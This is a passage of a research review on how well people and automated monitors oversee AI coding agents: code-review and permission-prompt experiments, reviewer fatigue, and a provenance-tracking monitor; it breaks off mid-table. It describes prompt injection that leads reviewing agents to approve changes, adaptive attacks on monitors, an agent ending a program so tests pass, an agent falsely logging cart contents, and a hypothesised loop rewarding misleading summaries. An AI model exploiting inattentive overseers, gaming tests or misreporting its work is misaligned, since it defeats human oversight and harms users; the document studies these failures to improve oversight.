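Suppose a diff changes `timeout=30` to `timeout=0` in a call to a library. In some libraries a timeout of zero means "wait forever", and in others it means "don't wait at all". The diff looks the same either way, so the reviewer has to look up the effect in the version of the library that the project has installed, because the meaning may have changed between versions.

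Configuration causes similar problems. One reviewer in the 2022 experiment missed the MD5 flaw because they expected another part of the software to set the algorithm. That assumption was wrong here but would be reasonable for many real programs, and a reviewer can't check this from the diff alone. Another reviewer noted that how serious the logging flaw was depended on who could read the logs compared with who could read the database. Access rights are usually set outside the code under review.

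Many flaws have no effect until the program receives a particular input. The holiday program works correctly for everyone who enters a positive number of days, so a reviewer has to think of entering a negative one. The large gap between the two flaws in the 2021 experiment suggests that people are much better at this when they already know the attack. Somebody who has seen SQL injection before recognises the pattern in the code and doesn't need to work out its effect.

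A diff is therefore closer to a detailed plan than to an effect. It is more trustworthy than the agent's description because version-control software produces it from the files themselves. But the experiments show that people often fail to predict what the change will do, even when they can see all the relevant code.

### Size, reading speed and time

The experimental changes were also short, at 137 to 160 lines. Braz and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for large changes, or for ones that address several issues at once, because these put more load on the reviewer's memory and attention. Evidence from a real project is consistent with this. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught security defects with reviews that missed them. According to the summary in *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of security-related reviews, whether a defect was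 caught depended on the time spent, the reviewer's experience and the complexity of the code, and tangled changes, which mix unrelated work, were a particular risk. None of these studies tested the same flaw in changes of different lengths, so they don't show how quickly the miss rate rises with size.

More time seems to help, up to a point. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, though the relationship was not significant for MD5, which depends on whether the reviewer recognises it. People who reported longer interruptions found the password less often. Concentration presumably declines eventually, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an older account of industrial practice, puts the start of the decline at 60 to 90 minutes.

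*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether people review code more slowly when they believe a machine wrote it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. Some sections had a header labelling them as AI-generated and giving the supposed prompt. People had in fact written all the code, and each section appeared with the label for some reviewers and without it for others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label.

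The eye tracker recorded how long a reviewer's gaze rested on each section and how far it jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The average rose from about 15 seconds to 20 on six lines of nested conditions, and from about 25 seconds to 40 on a 25-line section. The label made no real difference on very short, simple sections. It also had no clear overall effect on the length of the jumps, which differed noticeably only on the two shortest sections, by about the length of a word and in opposite directions. Reviewers who told the interviewers that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly had therefore mostly just looked at it for longer.

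Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, but they promised participants not to assess their performance and didn't score detection, so we don't know whether the extra seconds helped anyone find a mistake. They cite earlier eye-tracking work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more of the bugs. Jump length is also a rough proxy for care, since someone can read every word of a function without asking what happens when its input is negative.

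Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt in the label. Some treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code. Others treated it as a requirement, and their eyes went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Unlike an agent's explanation, the prompt records what a person asked for, so these reviewers were comparing the code with that person's intention, which is a more definite task than looking for anything that might be wrong. They could still miss a flaw that the prompt didn't mention.

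### Passing tests and working exploits

An overseer who doesn't trust their own reading of the code can look at test results, which record an effect of the change. People seem to rely on tests more when the author is a machine. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and others, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labeled as machine-generated.

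The value of a passing test depends on what it checks. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, designed an experiment that checks separately whether a repaired program still does its job and whether the attack that the repair should stop still works. Participants must fix a vulnerable Python program, by hand or with a language model. They can run a set of visible tests as often as they like. When they submit, the system also runs hidden security tests that try variants of the attack. A repair that passes the functional tests but fails any security test counts as a "fake fix".

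So far Biolo and colleagues have reported only a pilot, with eight doctoral students who submitted 16 repairs by hand and 16 with a small, older model, GPT-4o mini:

| | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Fake fixes | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 2 | 5 |
| With the model | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0 | 7 |

The researchers had expected the model to produce more fake fixes, but in the pilot it produced slightly fewer. There were too few repairs for the difference to mean anything. The pilot is more useful for showing that insecure repairs can pass functional tests. Excluding the repairs that timed out and one that ended in an error, only three manual repairs failed the security tests, and two of those passed all the functional tests. By Bayes' rule, passing the functional tests is weak evidence of security if secure repairs almost always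 pass and insecure ones pass two times out of three. Participants noticed that changing a single line could sometimes make the visible tests pass.

The same problem appears in larger studies of AI-written code. Biolo and colleagues cite a re-examination of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, which found that 31 per cent of the passing patches had passed because the tests were weak. They also cite a report by Baker and colleagues that a model being trained to make all its unit tests pass learned to end the program before the tests could run. The overseer would have seen a successful result that gave no information about the code.

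Running a working exploit is a much better test of a security fix, because it checks for the harmful effect directly. If the exploit still works, the fix has failed, whatever the agent wrote about it. A failed exploit shows only that the fix stopped that one attack, and a variant might still succeed. Biolo and colleagues acknowledge that their own hidden tests have this limit. Outside security, an overseer can similarly ask what observation would show that the change had gone wrong, and then look for it. For the deletion of untracked files, that means checking whether the dry run's list includes `measurements`.

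### Accidental flaws and disguised ones

The flaws in the experiments by Braz and her colleagues were copies of common mistakes, and the experimenters wanted reviewers to be able to find them. Two security engineers who tried the 2022 task beforehand spotted both flaws. Someone disguising a malicious patch would choose an unfamiliar flaw and put it where reviewers rarely look. The 2021 experiment gives some idea of how much familiarity helps reviewers, since the miss rate rose from 35 to 79 per cent when the flaw did not follow a well-known pattern, even though it was not disguised.

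Other features of the experiments make reviewers look better than they would be in practice. The experimenters asked them to take the task seriously. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 study, only 165 finished it, and those who stayed were probably more diligent than those who left. Each reviewer had one short change to read, while a working reviewer may have a queue.

On the other hand, the participants didn't know the code and had nothing at stake beyond a five-dollar donation to charity. Someone who maintains a payment system and is accountable for its failures may read more carefully, and will know things about it that an outsider couldn't. For accidental flaws, it is hard to say which influence is stronger. For disguised flaws, the true miss rate is probably higher than in the table, because familiarity and high stakes help reviewers only if something about the change makes them suspicious.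 For example, the backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression program, was introduced through ordinary maintenance work.

Automated reviewers can do better than the people in these experiments. In a test in *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three of them caught between 85 and 91 per cent of planted vulnerabilities, but they tended to miss those in code they didn't read or run.

### Should people stop reading code?

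Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that human review should no longer be compulsory. Monperrus makes the fullest case in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He argues first that agents can now serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing a team's standards and spreading knowledge of the code, at lower cost than people. Unlike a person reading a diff, an agent can take in the whole file, its history and the test suite, write a fix and run it.

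Monperrus's second argument is about the common arrangement in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain errors nobody would see without running the code. The reviewer approves because the code looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too much effort. The amount of code also keeps growing, but the number of reviewers doesn't. Monperrus would have a second, independent agent review the code. People would step in when that agent flags uncertainty or when a change exceeds a set risk threshold. They would still make the decisions about new architecture and about regulated code, where a named person has to bear legal responsibility.

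Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company grew by 200 per cent in a year, and that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Kent Beck, a programmer and author, writes in *Party of One for Code Review* that his AI assistant produces code faster than any human can review it. If reviewers miss four out of five unchecked numbers when they give a short change their full attention, they are unlikely to do better when hurried.

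Other parts of the case are weaker. Monperrus presents no new data, and his source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code is a 2015 article about reviews at Microsoft, which long predates coding agents. There is also evidence that automated reviewers leave a lot undone. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) cites c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, on which the review agents of mid-2026 together handled only about 40 per cent of real review tasks. Agents have been improving quickly, so that figure may become outdated.

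Monperrus himself acknowledges that a reviewing model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may share its blind spots, so he recommends using several different models and specialised security reviewers. An attacker can also hide instructions in a comment or variable name that lead the reviewing agent to approve the change. He accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem, and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.

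His argument about cost depends mostly on how many harmful changes a person would catch among those the automated reviewer has approved, but he gives no measurement of this. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful and the automated reviewer catches 9 of them. If people find the remaining one as often as they found the flaws in the experiments, a person who reads all the approved changes has perhaps a 20 per cent chance of catching it, or 60 per cent if they are looking for the right kind of problem. At ten minutes per change, this would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, which is hard to justify unless one harmful change would do extremely serious damage. Reading only the riskiest 200 changes would take about 33 hours, and could be well worth it if most of the danger is in those changes.

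The best reply to Monperrus, Blake Crosley's *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts much of his argument but questions the role it gives people. Crosley, a developer who runs the kind of agent pipeline Monperrus recommends, argues that when people stop inspecting code, their work moves to "owning the intent" that the code should satisfy. An automated reviewer can establish that a change meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted, unless somebody has told it. Monperrus concedes a version of this when he reserves for people the changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. That category may be much larger than he suggests, because people leave many requirements unwritten, as when the developer who asked for a tidy project folder didn't think to mention the readings.

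Anthropic runs its own automated reviewer on nearly every pull request. According to the company's *Code Review*, the reviewer posts its findings as comments and neither approves nor blocks the change. Addy Osmani and two co-authors call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy in an account of how the Claude Code team works, which the developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog (2026). They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) documents that practitioners elsewhere remain sharply divided over whether human review is still necessary.

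Monperrus wants the reviewing agent to ask a person for help when it is uncertain, but he also observes that a language model may silently approve a change when an unsure human reviewer would usually speak up. If so, the agent's worst mistakes would be among the changes it never refers to anyone. Training reviewing agents to report their confidence more accurately, as he proposes, would help, but overseers would still be relying on what an agent says. The risk threshold for sending a change to a person is safer if it depends on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the change touches the login code, adds a new library or alters the tests.

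## Experiments on people approving agents' commands, and reviewer fatigue

Unlike the reviewers in the code experiments, a person at a permission prompt is usually busy with something else and may answer dozens of prompts in a day. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that even among developers who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

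### One dangerous prompt per tester

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.

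Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused, a miss rate of 86 per cent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
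|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts are the kind of measurement that Monperrus's argument about the cost of human review lacked, though they cover commands rather than code changes. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that the automated reviewer blocked alone. Six is a small count and the true share could easily be twice as high, but even then the testers would have added little and missed most of the 11 per cent of commands that, as Willison points out, the automated reviewer doesn't stop.

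Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no work of their own at risk, and someone who thinks a machine is disposable may not care much if a command wipes it. Each person saw only one dangerous prompt, so nobody can tell which testers would have missed every such prompt and which lapsed only briefly. The company gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, which makes the 89 per cent hard to interpret.

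Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a browser game published on the software blog Scale X. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. They lose points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and the game freezes for a few seconds after a mistake. Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about ten per run, in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of the threats.

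A smaller experiment with a similar base rate gave a similar result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, a miss rate of 40 per cent. Thirty of those approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some people may have wanted. Without the call, the miss rate is 32 per cent.

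| | Participants | Share of harmful or unrequested actions | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One prompt per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Wauters | Over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 34% | No overall figure |
| Yan | 34 people | 39% | 40% | 6% |

The game's players met threats constantly and knew they were supposed to catch them. Such a warning can matter a great deal. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, adding a sentence or two about security tripled the share of reviewers who found a flaw. Time pressure probably made the players miss more threats, so the frequency of threats and the warning have to account for an even larger difference than the one in the table.

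The difference is also larger when similar commands are compared. Players missed only 11.7 per cent of the most blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 33 to 35 per cent of those that sent data out, ran untrusted code or read stored passwords. If Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands resembled the blatant ones, the 86 per cent should be compared with the 11.7 per cent. Most of the testers would then probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, although the game's players had chosen to play and may have been unusually interested in security.

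Players also refused many harmless commands. They caught every threat in 35.2 per cent of cases, but they caught every threat and blocked no more than one safe command in five in only 20.8 per cent. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a common way to clear out old build files, 45 per cent of the time, and a command that pointed the project at the company's own package server 59 per cent of the time. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who caught two-thirds of the threats and refused a fifth of the safe commands would refuse about 300 harmless commands for each harmful one.

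### The exact command was on the screen

The prompt showed the testers and players the command itself, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account, but most of the testers approved it anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether the description beside the command changed too. If a harmless description stayed in place, some testers may have read only that. The experiment can't show how far the agent's stated reasons misled anyone, but it does show that showing people an action is not enough to make them judge it.

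Sometimes the command doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs. Players most often missed the threat in `npm run analyze`, which they failed to catch 64.7 per cent of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script also sent data to an outside server. Players could have found the problem by reading the script, which the game displayed in a log just above the prompt. They missed the three threats of this type 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other threats that leaked data or ran untrusted code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the similar example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

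A command can also be safe for one person and harmful for another. Players split almost evenly on `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the settings file for a common command-line program, with 45.9 per cent approving it. Wauters notes that many developers keep nothing secret in that file, but others store passwords for online services there. As with `git clean`, nobody can tell from the command alone whether to approve it.

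People can misjudge a command because they don't read the prompt, or because reading it doesn't tell them the command's effect. A list of the files that a command would delete solves the second problem, but an inattentive person can skip a list as easily as a command. People seem to do better when a bad effect is obvious without their having to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Many had checked the code in some way, but their checks were too general to expose the defect, or they saw evidence of it and misread it.

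### Vigilance, habituation and rarity

People who click through prompts late in the day may be tired, but psychologists have studied at least three other processes that could cause the same behaviour.

One form of reviewer fatigue is a decline in vigilance. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

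Habituation, a weaker response to something repeated, can set in much faster. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Brain imaging also shows a weaker response to repeated images, which *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* connects with "warning fatigue". *When information security depends on font size* explains that people can even be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like familiar notifications. An approval prompt for a dangerous command fits that description well when it looks the same as fifty earlier prompts for harmless ones.

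The third process depends on how rare the targets are. People searching luggage scans for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that a change in frequency alone can raise miss rates from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate.

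To find out why, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, using a theory that splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

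Researchers disagree about whether the vigilance decline also comes from a stricter criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decline to a stricter criterion, while other experiments found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that people on a long watch may stop looking, which is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two explanations.

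### What could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent?

Fatigue during the session explains very little of the testers' failure. If they had kept refusing dangerous commands at the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have refused about 179 of the 1,053 instead of 143. The decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved, or 4 per cent. Near the start, the testers were already approving five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought that habit from their ordinary work, but a study of single sessions can't show this.

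A decline in vigilance could explain the later fall only if the sessions were long, and Anthropic reports the number of prompts but not the time they took. Fifty prompts would take about eight minutes at one every ten seconds, well short of Mackworth's half hour, but 50 minutes at one a minute. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas Mackworth's signals were brief and easy to miss.

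Habituation, by contrast, happens too quickly to explain why the refusal rate kept falling. If people stop reading after three similar messages, most testers would have stopped long before their fiftieth prompt, and many would have stopped before the dangerous one even when it came early. This would help explain why the refusal rate started so low.

The rarity of dangerous prompts fits the timing better, because each harmless prompt is a little more evidence that the next one will be harmless too. A tester who initially treats every possible frequency of dangerous prompts as equally likely would, after *n* harmless prompts, put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 7 after five prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty.

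Rarity could also account for the whole fall in refusals, from 17 per cent to 5, though the arithmetic can't show that it did. Suppose that the suspicion aroused by dangerous commands follows a bell curve, and that a tester refuses when suspicion passes a threshold. The threshold would have to rise by 0.69 standard deviations to produce that fall. In the search experiments, misses rose from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40, which requires a shift of 0.76 to 1.03. The laboratory effect may also be larger than the one at work. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and overseers rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

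By the same calculation, rarity alone does not explain why the game's players did so much better than the testers. Catching 66 per cent of threats rather than 13.6 per cent requires a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 2.3 for the most blatant threats. The warning, the players' interest and the fact that the testers had nothing to lose probably explain the rest.

The testers' attention may also have stayed the same. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the experimenters made the swap at a set time, testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would have been the fastest, and probably the least careful. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Wauters partly avoids this problem by comparing runs with the same number of commands. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and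 got worse towards the end. But they were also running out of time, and he acknowledges that they may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands.

If harmless prompts make people less suspicious, removing them should help. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the harmful share of the remaining prompts rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in this model sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. The model was built on scored actions and includes no human subjects.

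In Yan's experiment, however, fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. A second group of 35 first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money: always allow, always ask or never allow. They chose "always ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and about half of those were for unrequested actions. Explanations based on fatigue and on rarity both predict that this group would check more closely, but it approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything by hand. The comparison is loose because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

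### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The experiments above cover minutes or hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage also builds up over much longer periods.

Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failure that the machine can't handle. Agents make this harder because the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and must follow a plan that moves faster than anyone can read. So people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot a bad plan.

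Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves actions as long as the rationale is fluent. If developers count approvals as successes when they train the next model, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny. This is the process behind deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' theorem, except that here the evaluator also gets worse over time. The loop depends on developers using approval as a proxy for good results. A training signal based on effects, such as whether the user's files survived, would be less exposed to it, although an agent can sometimes interfere with such measurements too.

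The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Researchers have documented for decades that people lose skill and awareness under automation. For AI agents, the evidence is mostly interviews, developers' own reports and studies of other AI tools, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. A critic could argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. This difference explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it.

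They propose six groups of remedies:

- **Strategic friction:** overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on.
- **Decision design:** developers limit which actions need approval, group related actions into one review and let software check whatever doesn't require judgement.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** organisations watch for falling review times or refusal rates, and plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether overseers catch them.
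- **Training and exercises:** overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Workload and scheduling:** overseers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** organisations choose overseers who have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and don't have to meet output targets that discourage scrutiny.

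Mackworth's results support breaks, but they count against training that only tells people to concentrate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can meet a target for review time by waiting before they click. A falling refusal rate can be a sign of better agents as well as of tired reviewers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns developers who let software learn from past approvals that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

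Canaries (planted test cases) have had the most direct test, though not with agents. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards that it had been there, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. The planted trials raised the overall share of trials with a T from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, and a later experiment suggested that this increase mattered more than the feedback.

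But when the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but didn't make them search more thoroughly. If the same holds for permission prompts, planting only destructive commands will make overseers better at noticing destructive commands, but probably no better at noticing that someone has changed a familiar script.

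## Experiments that change what the reviewer is shown

Planted test prompts can make reviewers look more carefully, but even a careful reviewer can't tell from `npm run analyze` what the script it runs will do. Several researchers have therefore kept the reviewer's task the same and changed the evidence shown.

### The same requests on four screens

Hossain and colleagues also tested the approval screen they designed for the invoice case described earlier. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

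In the invoice case, every part of the agent's request to send `report.csv` looks acceptable, but the file contains raw invoice rows and the user had allowed only summary totals. The four screens gave reviewers different help in making that connection:

- The short description said what the agent wanted to do, as a conventional prompt does.
- The exact arguments added details such as the tool, the file and the recipient.
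- The full log added the user's restriction and every recorded event in time order, including the selection of the raw rows. A reviewer could work out the problem from this, but had to find the relevant events and connect them.
- The linked consequence was the screen described earlier. It contained the same facts as the log, but a statement just above the buttons explained that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement didn't call the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction.

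| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Linked consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which cut the miss rate from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent. The rate was another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were arranged around the consequence. After adjustment for differences between participants, scenarios and task types, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement may therefore help a great deal, make no difference or do slight harm. Hossain and colleagues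 did not register their analyses in advance.

People with the fuller screens were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain their extra refusals. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 54 to 91, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10 to 17. Across all the decisions, sensitivity, which measures the separation between harmful and harmless requests, grew from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked consequence.

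The extra false alarms would still matter in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers with either of these two screens would refuse about 185 harmless requests for each harmful one they refused. Reviewers shown the linked consequence would catch more of the harm but also interrupt more legitimate work. The linked consequence also took twice as long to judge as the short description, and people rated both of the fuller screens as much more demanding. Reviewers who answer dozens of prompts a day might stop reading them.

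When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked consequence. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases, and that a small diagram of how each file led to the next might work better. The numbers are small, and 7 of 30 is close to the linked screen's overall miss rate, so the result doesn't show that long chains are unusually hard.

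People with the linked screen also approved 7 of 40 requests whose exact arguments were enough to reveal the violation, for example because the recipient was prohibited. The experiment is good evidence for showing people effects and the user's own restriction. But none of the four screens included the agent's reasons for approving the action, so the experiment can't show how well this would work beside a persuasive rationale.

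### Recording effects without the agent's account

The people in this study always saw true statements about the consequences. In a working system, software would have to produce those statements. Hossain and colleagues built and tested a monitor to do this, which uses only a record of the agent's actual calls, their arguments and their observed effects.

The monitor also tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything the monitor saw going into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file *z* and the inputs were *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

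*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

so *L*(*z*) contains at least every source behind every input. This rule is cautious on purpose, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. It also means that a file of permitted totals has the raw invoices among its sources. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file as well as what it started from. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the predicted effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

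To test detection, Hossain and colleagues scripted 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests by writing five variants of each of 24 scenario pairs. The monitor flagged 107 of the harmful requests, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It raised false alerts on 5 harmless requests and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in a single step, but 69 of the 80 that could be detected only by connecting steps.

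Hossain and colleagues tested blocking with two small language models as agents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and no human reviewers. Each agent did 120 runs with hostile instructions. When the system approved everything, Llama carried out 52 harmful actions and Qwen 58. When it blocked violations and unknowns, they carried out 6 and 7. Out of 120 legitimate tasks, the number finished fell from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen. Blocking therefore prevented most of the harmful actions without human review. The researchers propose letting software handle the clear cases and sending people the unknown ones, with a note of what evidence is missing.

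Given a record of effects but not the user's restriction, the monitor caught just 30 of the 80 violations that could be detected only by connecting steps, and its false alerts tripled. An overseer who judges effects still needs to know the purpose behind the task, but can learn it from the user instead of the agent.

The monitor also depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7 per cent. Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced the number it caught to 60. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring screen. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the overreliance it was meant to prevent, and they recommend an experiment that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

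### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

An overseer can also look at how the agent did its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and much of the research team worked at Microsoft Research.

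In the opening study, people supervised the agent as it worked. They could see its steps, summaries and screenshots and correct it at any time. Even so, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed.

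The researchers then designed three summaries of a finished task and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. The first was a flowchart of the process, and the second was a short text that linked its claims to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership didn't want guest passes. People could always consult the agent's full record.

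| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
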